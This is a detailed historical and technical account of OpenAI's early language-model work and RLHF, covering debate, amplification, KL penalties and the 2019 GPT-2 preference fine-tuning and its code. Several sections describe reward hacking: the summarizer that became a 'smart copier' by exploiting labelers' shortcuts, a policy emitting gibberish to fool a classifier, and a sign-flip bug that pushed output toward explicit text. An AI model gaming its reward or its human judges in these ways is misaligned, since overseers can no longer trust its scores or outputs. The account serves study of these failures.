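In April 2017, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever) described an LSTM trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training used no sentiment labels, yet one of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. This "sentiment neuron" alone could be used to classify film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised the figure only to 92.9%. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network generated reviews with the matching sentiment. Jozefowicz also worked on OpenAI Five and Dactyl, so the language work had some connection to the work on games and robotics.

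However, the network was trained only on product reviews. Its accuracy on reviews of local businesses rose by just over one percentage point when the number of labelled examples increased 10,000-fold.

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced GPT in June 2018 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. It used a transformer, a type of network that can look back directly at earlier tokens instead of relying on a running memory. They first trained it to predict text in about 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it on labelled examples of each task. It set new records on 9 of 12 tasks, which showed that one pretrained model could be adapted to many uses. It had 117 million parameters, according to Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023), fewer than the final version of OpenAI Five.

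GPT-2 followed in February 2019, with up to 1.5 billion parameters and training text from 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (Radford et al., OpenAI, 2019) reported that it could write coherent paragraphs. It could also summarize, translate and answer questions at a rudimentary level, without training for any of those tasks. It still made basic mistakes about the physical world, such as describing fires burning under water.

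### Iterated amplification and debate

The 2017 experiments relied on people being able to tell which of two clips was better. That is easy enough for a backflip. But a person comparing two economic policies, or two ways to secure a large computer network, might not know which was better, and waiting years for the outcome would be too slow.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed giving the person copies of the model as assistants, a method they called iterated amplification. Suppose the person has to identify the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. The person breaks the task into smaller questions, such as what could go wrong in each chapter. Copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains to produce the combined answer directly. At first the model's answers are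 useless, so the person does all the work. Once it can handle easy questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and those answers become its next training examples.

The experiments used five small puzzles, with a short program in place of the person. In one puzzle, the model had to work out where an item ends up after as many as 64 repeats of the same shuffle. Since 64 shuffles are 32 followed by another 32, a model that can handle 32 can help produce the answers for 64. It takes six doublings to reach 64 from a single shuffle. The model learned the puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

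Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that this didn't show whether people can split up real questions. They also expected realistic tasks to need far more examples, and perhaps "a high-quality language model" to imitate the person's part in the process.

In debate, which the team had proposed in May 2018, two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know about passports beforehand, because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever the other left out. Training uses self-play, as in Go and Dota 2, but the human judge decides who wins.

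In principle, a debate can settle questions far too big for the judge to work through alone. Suppose Alice gives the wrong count of prime numbers below a million. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. At least one of those counts must be wrong, so Bob picks a half with a wrong count and asks her to split it again. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

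Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues called an empirical question. A good speaker might also sway the judge. The researchers' only experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two agents took turns revealing pixels to a simple image classifier, each trying to make it choose a different answer. With six pixels, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The researchers wanted debates in ordinary language, but the dialogue programs of the time were far from good enough.

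OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) called language "a necessary ingredient" for both methods, which are meant to uncover the reasoning behind people's preferences. A person can pick the better of two Atari clips without giving a reason, but someone checking a policy proposal has to ask questions, and the model has to understand them.

### Earlier reinforcement learning on text

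Language researchers had been working for several years on how to use reinforcement learning on a model that could already write. OpenAI's work on games and robotics had not shown how to do this.

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) addressed two problems with how translation models are usually trained. A model learns to predict each word of a human translation from the correct words before it. In use, it has only its own words to go on, so an early mistake can lead to more mistakes in the rest of the sentence. Training also scores the model word by word, although people judge the whole translation. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato wrote the paper with colleagues including Wojciech Zaremba, who helped found OpenAI a few weeks later.

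Ranzato and colleagues therefore rewarded the model based on the finished text's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, or ROUGE, for summaries. They began with a model trained in the usual way, applied reinforcement learning to only the last few words of each text, and gradually extended it towards the beginning. This beat ordinary training on translation, summarization and image captions. OpenAI later also applied reinforcement learning to GPT-2 after ordinary training, but Ranzato and colleagues' reward was still a formula. OpenAI's 2019 post quoted a warning that such rewards "can be detrimental to model quality".

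The KL penalty came from research on music. In *Sequence Tutor* (2017), Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained a network on melodies and then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory. A network trained only on the rules can forget what real melodies are like and produce something dull that breaks none of them. To prevent this, they borrowed an idea from control theory and penalized the policy for moving away from the original network. For a single choice, the best policy under such a penalty is

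$$\pi(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where p(x) is the probability that the original network gives to option x, r(x) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

In an invented example, the original network gives C a probability of 60%, G 30% and F sharp 10%. The rules give a reward of 1 for C or G and 0 for F sharp, and β is 1. Without the penalty, any policy that avoids F sharp is optimal, including one that always plays C. With the penalty, the best policy plays C 64% of the time, G 32% and F sharp 4%. The wrong note becomes rarer, but C remains exactly twice as likely as G because both earn the same reward. A larger β would keep all three closer to their original probabilities.

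When Ziegler and colleagues added a KL penalty to GPT-2's reward in 2019, they credited earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, who had trained their network with forms of Q-learning. This use of KL divergence therefore didn't come from TRPO or PPO.

Florian Böhm and colleagues published *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* in September 2019, shortly before OpenAI's paper. They trained a reward model on 2,500 human ratings of news summaries and then used it to train a summarizer. People preferred its summaries to those from a system trained on ROUGE. OpenAI was therefore not the first to train a summarizer on a reward learned from people, but it worked on a larger scale and with a much stronger language model.

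### The Charter, the new company and Microsoft

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, committed the company to safety research but also to staying at the cutting edge of what AI could do, on the grounds that working on safety and policy alone wouldn't be enough. A safety team that helped build larger models was therefore following company policy. In February 2019, OpenAI quoted the Charter to explain why it was withholding the full GPT-2, which it feared people would use to produce deceptive or abusive text. By early 2020, the Charter had taken on a "quasi-religious quality" inside the company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020).

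In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm because, according to *OpenAI Under Fire*, it needed far more money to keep up with rivals such as DeepMind. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, with a cap on its returns that neither company would disclose, according to Fortune.

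According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), language models helped secure that deal. Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft, and neither Dota 2 nor the robot hand had impressed him. He wanted a system that could digest books and answer questions about science. In April 2019 a group of OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, which was just enough to win him over. If Hao's account is right, OpenAI had a strong financial reason to build larger language models by that spring, regardless of what the safety team wanted.

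### Was human feedback a reason to build larger models?

Amodei later called RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up" and said the earlier models weren't smart enough for it. He was speaking in *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the co-founders of Anthropic, the company he left OpenAI to start. Hao gives a similar account, in which Amodei wanted to take human feedback beyond simulated backflips, found GPT too limited and worked with Radford to build a bigger model.

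The papers from 2018 partly support this. Amodei, Christiano and Irving wrote that dialogue models were too weak for debate a month before GPT came out, and the amplification paper mentioned the need for a good language model four months before GPT-2, so Amodei didn't invent the motive after ChatGPT made RLHF famous. He also told Hao in 2019 that his team wanted a language model "that humans can give feedback on and interact with", although the remark comes from a book published six years later.

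But Radford's research had begun without that motive. The GPT paper justified pretraining on the grounds that labelled data was scarce and ordinary text was plentiful. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, which Amodei co-wrote, listed writing assistants, translation and better dialogue agents among the possible uses, but didn't mention training on human feedback. That omission is only weak evidence about OpenAI's motives, since a launch post doesn't have to list them all. In the September 2019 post, the researchers said they wanted to bring safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans". That explains why they worked on language, but not why OpenAI had made GPT-2 so large.

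Amodei has given other reasons. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that GPT convinced him a language model was "halfway to everywhere", because a little fine-tuning let it do so many other tasks. His belief in scale began at the Chinese company Baidu, where he noticed that larger speech recognition models did better, and it grew stronger when he saw the same pattern in Dota and robotics at OpenAI. When the investment firm a16z asked what led to GPT-3, he talked about how much a model could learn from predicting the next word. He told Fortune in 2023 that the group who left OpenAI to found Anthropic had believed both that more computing would keep improving the models and that scale alone wouldn't be enough.

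In the same Anthropic conversation, another co-founder added that the safety team had also studied scaling to forecast AI progress, so that people would take its warnings seriously. Amodei agreed, which undercuts his phrase "the whole reason". His account may also be self-interested. He describes himself on his website as the leader of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and a co-inventor of RLHF, and it suits him if the models were built for the sake of RLHF.

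Human feedback was probably a real reason for the safety team to help build GPT-2, but it is much less convincing as the main reason for GPT-3. Hao reports that Sutskever wanted GPT-3 to test his ideas about scale, Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. The safety team also didn't need the largest model available for its first experiments, which used a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. That was more than six times the size of GPT but only about half the size of the version that OpenAI had announced in February.

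## Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences (2019)

OpenAI published the results of those first experiments on 19 September 2019. Ziegler and colleagues had trained GPT-2 on four tasks. Two were to continue passages of fiction, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The method worked well on the style tasks, but on the summary tasks the models mostly learned to copy sentences from the source. The paid labelers liked these copied summaries much more than the researchers did.

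### The best of four

For each label, GPT-2 wrote four continuations of the same passage and a person picked the best. The Atari experiments had used pairs of clips, but someone judging text has to read the passage first, and choosing among four continuations gives more information per reading. An earlier version of the project asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the policy changed. When most of the scores were 7s and 8s, careless labelers could also pass the quality checks with simple strategies.

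Scale AI, a data-labeling company, supplied the freelance labelers. The researchers gave Scale short instructions and about 100 examples they had labeled themselves. Scale included questions with agreed answers among the tasks and dropped freelancers who did badly on them.

The reward model started as a copy of GPT-2, because a network has to understand language to judge it, and pretraining had already supplied much of that understanding. The researchers added a final layer, with random initial values, that produces a single score. If the four continuations score r₀, r₁, r₂ and r₃, the predicted probability that a person picks continuation b is

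$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{\sum_{i} e^{r_i}}$$

which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to four. Suppose the scores are 1, 0, 0 and −1. The model then gives the first continuation a 53% chance of winning and the last a 7% chance. The loss, again minus the logarithm of the probability of the person's choice, is 0.63 if the person picks the first and 2.63 if the person picks the last.

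The paper's loss formula is missing a minus sign. Minimizing it as printed would push the probability of every chosen continuation towards zero, training the model to rate rejected continuations higher. This is evidently a misprint, since the finished models wrote text that labelers liked, and Stiennon and colleagues included the sign in their version a year later.

Next, a second copy of GPT-2, the policy, wrote continuations, the reward model scored them, and PPO updated the policy. Training ran for 2 million episodes of one continuation each. The policy wrote 24 tokens per continuation in the style tasks and up to 75 in the summaries. The reward still included a hand-written rule that gave a style continuation a fixed score of −1 if it had no full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens, because the researchers wanted to show labelers text that stopped roughly at the end of a sentence.

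The researchers also tried to use a single network as both policy and reward model, hoping this would keep the reward model strong enough to resist exploitation. They couldn't get this to work. The policy trained on 2 million episodes, but the reward model had at most 60,000 labels, so a shared network would have to repeat the labels so many times to keep pace with policy training that it would overfit to them.

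### What the KL penalty was for

The policy did not train on the reward model's score alone. For a prompt x and a continuation y, the full reward was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where r is the reward model's score, π is the policy, ρ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's continuations, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models. (For the style tasks, the reference was a GPT-2 that the researchers had already trained further on fiction.)

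Suppose β is 0.1 and a cheerful sentence scores 2. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to write it, the logarithm of that ratio is 3.0 and the reward is 2 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.7. Suppose a string of nonsense scores 8, but the policy is 100 times as likely as the reference model to choose each of its 24 tokens. The logarithm is then 24 × 4.6, or about 110, and the reward is about 8 − 0.1 × 110 = −3, well below the reward for the cheerful sentence.

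Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for three reasons. It kept the policy's writing varied, because a policy that always produced the same text would make that text far more probable than the reference model did, which would increase the penalty. It also kept the policy's writing close to the kind of text that people had compared, where the reward model's scores were meaningful. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the goal, because labelers judged only mood or description and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the story coherent and on topic.

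The researchers tested the policy without the penalty, replacing the labelers with a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. One passage ended "He had given her so much and she", and the policy continued "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated this 99.97% likely to be positive, and the policy continued other passages in exactly the same way. Replacing the penalty with a simple bonus for randomness produced different gibberish, including "Love this ride instantly tightly". Encouraging randomness was therefore not enough, and the policy also had to be kept close to ordinary English.

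In the main style experiments, the researchers adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for description. A fairly small shift at each token was enough to change the mood of a passage. Ten nats over 24 tokens is about 0.42 per token, so the policy was typically about one and a half times as likely as the reference model to pick each token it wrote.

Recent papers claim less for the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that it limits the damage from a faulty reward but doesn't fix the reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), language models trained to please a weak judge model exploited it to a similar degree at all four penalty weights tested. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the penalty helps only where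 the starting model behaves better than the model that training would produce without the penalty. That condition clearly held for a policy that would otherwise write "These These These", but less clearly for summaries, since plain GPT-2 was bad at them.

### Cheerful and descriptive fiction

The review classifier also helped test the method, much as synthetic labels had on Atari. Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could check how many labels were needed to learn it. With a smaller GPT-2 of 124 million parameters, training on 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices worked nearly as well as training on the classifier directly. The researchers could also estimate the best reward any policy could reach at a given divergence. After 2 million episodes, PPO was still well short of that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

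Real labelers were easier to satisfy. They preferred the continuations of a model trained with only 5,000 comparisons to plain GPT-2's in 88% of cases for sentiment and 86% for description. In one passage, three people walk up to a police station counter where a senior constable is studying some papers. Plain GPT-2 has him ask whether he can help, while in one of the trained model's versions he stands up and smiles, "obviously pleased to see them".

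Increasing the number of human comparisons from 5,000 to 20,000 hardly helped. The model trained on the larger set beat the other in only 52% of cases on the sentiment task and 53% on the description task.

The comparison with the review classifier is more informative. Labelers preferred the model trained on their own choices to the model trained on the classifier 77% of the time. The classifier had learned the language of happy customers, and this showed in the fiction. One continuation from the classifier-trained model, in a conversation about a local politician, ended "I love that story. You should read it again." The 5,000 human choices conveyed what the researchers wanted better than a classifier built from a large set of reviews did.

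These texts were a sentence or two long, and the judges came from the same pool of labelers who had trained the model. Ziegler and colleagues called that kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows only that a model has learned to please the labelers, who may be wrong. The risk seems small for cheerfulness. The style results have also been largely reproduced outside OpenAI. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes a reimplementation of the released code whose learning curves on both style tasks nearly matched the original's.

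### Summaries that beat the human ones

For summarization, the researchers collected 60,000 comparisons while the policy trained. The table shows the share of texts for which labelers preferred the resulting model's summary to another summary. Each figure is based on 1,024 texts, with three labelers voting on each.

| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
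| GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then human feedback | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile, because a model that beats human writers 96% of the time ought to beat a program that keeps only the first three sentences. The ROUGE scores were another warning, since the model scored worse than ordinary supervised fine-tuning on both kinds of text.

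The researchers found that the model's summaries were almost entirely copied from the source. The next table uses figures from OpenAI's announcement to show how often each model's sentences came word for word from the source. It also shows how many of 30 summaries the researchers judged accurate, meaning that the source supported every statement.

| Summaries by | Copied, Reddit | Copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
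|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then human feedback | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human feedback only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Ziegler and colleagues called the models "smart copiers" because they copied selectively. On news articles, the model opened its summary with the article's first three words 78% of the time. When the article began with an uninformative label such as "Winner:", the figure dropped to 1.4%. On Reddit posts, it fell from 28% to 0.2% when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". Human feedback may not have caused this, since plain GPT-2 also skipped such openings.

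Copying made sense given the labeling instructions. Labelers were instructed to reject summaries with information that wasn't in the source, but not to avoid copied ones. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined unrelated facts. GPT-2 occasionally copied even before fine-tuning. Those summaries were accurate and labelers picked them, so training made copying more common and produced summaries that were dull but mostly true.

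That doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries, which the researchers found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's explanation was that labelers wanted to work quickly and had found a shortcut: "if the summary copies, then select it." Checking for copied sentences takes far less time than reading a long post and comparing four summaries.

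The evidence for the shortcut is decent but not conclusive. On Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same option 61% of the time and two labelers 46%, but a researcher and a labeler agreed only 38% of the time, where random choice would give 25%. This pattern would be expected if the labelers shared a habit that the researchers lacked. On sentiment, by contrast, labelers agreed with researchers slightly more than with one another, 44% against 38%. But some of these figures have margins of error of five points, and the summaries in this check came from plain GPT-2, which rarely copied. The paper is also inconsistent, since its main text reports the rates between labelers as the rates between researchers and labelers.

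Some of the human-written summaries were also easy to beat. Reddit users had summarized their own posts, and one summarized a long, heartfelt post about a singer as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues checked cases where new labelers preferred a news article's first three sentences to the human-written summary, and they generally agreed with the labelers. On Reddit posts, though, these more closely supervised labelers rated simple copying poorly, whereas the 2019 labelers had preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time. The shortcut therefore probably distorted the Reddit results much more than the news results.

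### How copying resembles a game exploit

Like the boat in CoastRunners, which collected points without racing, the smart copier collected votes while doing very little summarizing. Both learned an easy way to get a high score, and by that score they beat people who were doing the task properly. Because the scores looked excellent, the researchers discovered the problem in both cases by looking at what the agent did.

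The flaw in CoastRunners was in the game's points, and Clark and Amodei had proposed human judgment as a remedy. When OpenAI tried that in 2019, the human judgments were themselves flawed. The reward model seems to have learned the labelers' preferences quite well, so another 60,000 labels of the same kind would only have taught it the shortcut more thoroughly.

The KL penalty also did little to discourage copying. It penalizes text to which the reference model assigns a low probability, but a sentence copied from a news article is fluent and on topic, so it incurs little penalty.

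The closest precedent is the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The camera angle fooled the people judging the hand, whereas the summary labelers could see that a summary was copied but had a reason to choose it anyway, since doing so saved them time. OpenAI had to change how it instructed, supervised and checked the labelers, because no change to the reward formula or the simulator would fix the problem.

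The copying result is also harder to reproduce than the style results. When Hugging Face's researchers ran the summarization code in 2023, the reward rose as expected, but the policy overfitted in a different way and they struggled to reproduce the "smart copier" behavior. They did only one run, which took almost four days, and OpenAI's original data had been partly corrupted or lost. Their difficulty is therefore stronger evidence that the training was fragile than that the original copying result was wrong.

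### The reversed sign

In one run, the policy learned to write the worst text it could because a code refactor had introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. A reversed reward would normally produce gibberish, which is easy to notice, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty.

OpenAI never published the exact details. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by two writers who go by Jai and Writer, gives a plausible reconstruction in which the whole reward R changed sign, and so did the penalty inside it. The two changes cancelled out for the penalty but left the reward model's score reversed.

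To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose β is 0.1. A cheerful continuation scores 2, while an offensive one and a string of gibberish each score −3. The logarithm in the penalty is 10 for the two fluent texts and 100 for the gibberish.

| Reward | Cheerful | Offensive | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 1 | −4 | −13 |
| Whole reward reversed | −1 | 4 | 13 |
| Whole reward and penalty reversed | −3 | 2 | −7 |

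Cheerful text gets the highest reward under the intended setup. If only the sign of the whole reward is reversed, gibberish does, and if the penalty's sign is also reversed, offensive text does. In that last case the penalty, which was meant as a safeguard, kept the offensive text well written.

The instructions for the sentiment task told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it was given was innocent. New labels would have made this worse, because each rejection would have taught the reward model that explicit text was bad, and the reversed reward would have pushed the policy further towards it.

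The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. The labelers could only pick the best of four continuations and had no way to report that all four were terrible. The researchers suggested adding an equivalent of the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the assembly line, which would have let a labeler end the run.

### Collecting labels in batches

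For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues followed the 2017 paper's advice to keep collecting feedback during training. Their system trained the reward model before the first episode, retrained it 19 times, and paused the policy's training whenever the labels fell behind schedule.

Collecting labels online didn't help on the style tasks, where a model trained only on labels for plain GPT-2's text did just as well. On summaries, labelers preferred the model with online labels to one with offline labels 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but its detailed results give 64%.) The offline model's Reddit summaries were also often inaccurate. Still, each version came from a single run, and the results varied a lot between runs. For example, the model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts, though the extra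 labels are very unlikely to have done harm.

The online system was hard to debug and made label quality harder to control. Labeling, reward modeling and PPO all ran at once, so a bug in any of them broke everything, and the researchers often had to switch to offline training to find the fault. Scale had to return each label within about 30 minutes, which left little time to check it. By the time Scale identified a bad labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. Scale's test questions used text from plain GPT-2, so they became easier to tell apart from the real ones as the policy changed. The researchers believed that poor data limited their results and that the online system had made the data worse.

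Some of the disagreement came from the task itself. If one summary is accurate but incomplete and another is complete but clumsy, honest people will weigh those faults differently. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe what was wrong with a summary, or to correct it. Labelers who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both are faults.

For future work, the researchers planned to collect labels in batches. People would compare samples from a large batch of text written by the pretrained model, and the researchers would train a reward model on those comparisons and hold it fixed while PPO trained the policy. They would then collect a new batch from the improved policy, retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, and repeat. Scale could label each batch without rushing, and the researchers could work on one component without running the others.

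The plan was risky because Atari agents had badly exploited fixed reward models. In *on learning to summarize*, a 2020 blog post about this paper and its successor, nostalgebraist was puzzled that OpenAI had moved to fixed reward models after warning against them in 2017. One reader replied that the 2017 system had no KL penalty to stop the policy from overfitting to the reward model. This explanation is plausible and fits the success of offline labels in the style tasks.

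Another reader had used the 2019 method to generate music and deliberately let the divergence go high to see what exploits would appear. Labeling those exploits as bad didn't help much, because the policy found slightly different ones.

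## What the GPT-2 training code kept from Baselines (2019)

In their 2019 paper, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they trained the policy with "the PPO2 version" of PPO from Baselines, using default values for every setting they didn't list. This is the most direct technical link between OpenAI's work on games and its work on language. The team also released its training code as OpenAI's *lm-human-preferences*, so readers can compare it with PPO2 step by step.

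The release covers only offline collection, and OpenAI tested it only on the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. OpenAI no longer updates the code. According to its guide, the code may no longer work because OpenAI moved its files from Google's cloud to Microsoft's.

### Evidence that the code came from PPO2

The GPT-2 program has its own PPO update in `train_policy.py`. It is unclear from the paper and the guide whether the programmers adapted lines from PPO2 or wrote the update from scratch. But the program clips the value network's predictions and normalizes the advantages, two steps that are in PPO2 but not in the 2017 PPO paper. A programmer working only from the PPO paper would probably have omitted at least the value clipping.

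Value clipping stops the value network from changing a prediction too much in one batch. Suppose the network predicted 0.4 for some state before the update, the correct answer is 1.0 and the clipping range is 0.2. Once the new prediction reaches 0.7, the program compares its squared error, (0.7 − 1.0)² = 0.09, with the squared error of the prediction clipped to 0.6, (0.6 − 1.0)² = 0.16. The program uses the larger error. Because that error stays at 0.16 if the prediction rises a little further, the gradient is zero and the network stops learning from that example until the next batch.

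This step may not be useful. According to the ICLR Blog Track, Engstrom and colleagues found no evidence that it helps on simulated robots, and 2021 tests by Andrychowicz and others suggested that it hurts performance. Its presence in the GPT-2 code is therefore better evidence of inheritance from Baselines than ratio clipping, which any version of PPO would include.

The projects also shared a contributor, Alec Radford, who co-wrote the PPO and GPT-2 papers and was on the author list for Baselines. The matching steps alone don't rule out another PPO program inside OpenAI as the source, but together with the citation they are strong evidence that it was PPO2.

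### What changed for text

The next table compares PPO2's settings for games and robots with the GPT-2 code's settings for the style tasks.

| | Step | PPO2 | GPT-2 code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Ratio clipping | Yes (range 0.1 on Atari) | Yes (range 0.2) |
| Kept | Clipped value function | Yes | Yes |
| Kept | Normalized advantages | Yes | Yes |
| Kept | Passes over each batch | 4 on Atari, 10 on robots | 4 |
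| Kept | Learning rate that falls to zero | From 0.00025 on Atari | From 0.0000141 |
| Changed | Discount factor | 0.99 | 1 |
| Changed | Dropout | None in its standard networks | Switched off in GPT-2 |
| Changed | Score for the task | Possible at any step | Only at the end of the text |
| Added | KL penalty on each token | No | Yes |
| Added | Controller for the penalty's weight | No | Yes |

The discount factor had to change to 1 so that every token would get full credit for the score, which comes at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first token of a 75-token summary would get only about 48% of the credit, although the opening words matter as much as any others.

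Dropout would have interfered with ratio clipping because its randomness can change a token's probability from 20% to 25% between two calculations with the same policy. PPO would then compute a ratio of 1.25, as if the policy had changed, even though its parameters had not. The PPO paper had listed compatibility with dropout as an advantage over TRPO, but the GPT-2 team did not use dropout.

The batches also grew. With the usual Atari settings, Baselines collected 1,024 steps of play and split them into four portions, so each update used 256 actions. The GPT-2 code collected 1,024 continuations of 24 tokens and used all 24,576 actions in every update. Its learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the network, started about 18 times lower than on Atari. That was probably sensible, since large changes might have damaged what the network had learned in pretraining.

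### A reward for every token

The GPT-2 paper's reward formula applies one penalty to the whole text. PPO2 expects a reward at each step, so the code splits the penalty among the tokens:

$$r_t = -\beta\left[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \rho(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here π is the policy, ρ is the reference model, y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} is the part of the continuation before it. The last token also receives the reward model's score.

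In Hugging Face's example, the prompt is "usually" and the continuation is ", he would". The table uses the probabilities from this example, with β set to 0.15 and a final score of 0.4.

| Token | Reference model | Policy | Log-ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | 3.6% | 2.6% | −0.3315 | 0.050 |
| he | 0.68% | 0.65% | −0.0426 | 0.006 |
| would | 2.1% | 3.9% | 0.6351 | 0.4 − 0.095 = 0.305 |

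The three rewards add up to 0.361, which matches the result of the formula for the whole text. The comma gets a small bonus because the policy was less likely than the reference model to choose it. Drifting from the reference model can't produce a net bonus on average, because the KL divergence between the two models is never negative.

Splitting the penalty across tokens helps PPO assign credit. If the whole penalty came at the end, the return from "would" onwards would be 0.361, including 0.056 from the two earlier tokens. With a penalty on each token, that return is 0.305 and depends only on the choice of "would" and the final score.

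Hugging Face's guide leaves out the minus sign when it describes this calculation. The printed version gives "would" a reward of 0.495, which would encourage the policy to move away from the reference model. The mistake is probably only in the text, because the accompanying program's results closely matched OpenAI's.

### The controller

Choosing β in advance made runs hard to compare. Ziegler and colleagues found that two runs with the same β but different random seeds could end up at quite different KL divergences from the reference model, and a policy that had drifted further might get a higher reward for that reason alone.

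For some experiments, they therefore chose a target divergence and let the program adjust β after each batch:

$$e = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}} - 1,\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\left(1 + \frac{n}{H}\,e\right)$$

In this formula, n is the number of texts in the batch and H, the horizon, sets how slowly β changes. If the divergence is 9 nats and the target is 6, the error is 9/6 − 1 = 0.5, which the program clips to 0.2. With a batch of 1,024 and a horizon of 10,000, β rises by 0.1024 × 0.2, or about 2%, from 0.15 to 0.153.

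A divergence of 60 nats would also raise β by only 2%, because of the clipping. If the divergence stayed too high, β would double after about 34 batches, out of nearly 2,000 in a full run. The controller can therefore correct gradual drift but has little effect on a sudden change.

PPO2 had no such controller. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert sees an earlier form of the idea in the PPO paper's adaptive KL penalty, though that penalty limited how much the policy changed in each update rather than its distance from the reference model. (Hugging Face's guide says the GPT-2 controller compares the policy with its previous version, but the formula in the GPT-2 paper uses the reference model.) The similarity suggests that the controller may have come from the penalty, especially since Radford worked on both papers, but Ziegler and colleagues didn't name a source for it.

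### Reproducing the program in 2023

Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra, who wrote the Hugging Face guide, rebuilt the program in PyTorch, a newer software library than the version of TensorFlow that OpenAI had used. To check their work, they also had to run the original, which needed eight graphics processors of a type that only Amazon rented in the right configuration, at about $31 an hour.

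Huang and his co-authors matched OpenAI's learning curves on the style tasks only after copying many small details. For example, OpenAI's program sharpens the policy's probabilities by dividing the network's raw outputs by a number below 1, called the temperature. When they left this division out of the probability calculation in an informal test, the KL divergence rose too fast and performance got worse.

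The most surprising detail was a difference in how TensorFlow and PyTorch implement Adam, the standard algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. The two libraries add the constant at different points in the calculation. If the constant and a parameter's first gradient are both 0.00001, and Adam's other settings have their usual values, PyTorch first moves the parameter by half the learning rate, while TensorFlow moves it by about 3% of the learning rate. The difference fades as training continues.

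The guide's authors fed the same texts and rewards to three versions of Adam and measured the policy after two passes of training.

| Measure | OpenAI's original | PyTorch's Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow-style Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
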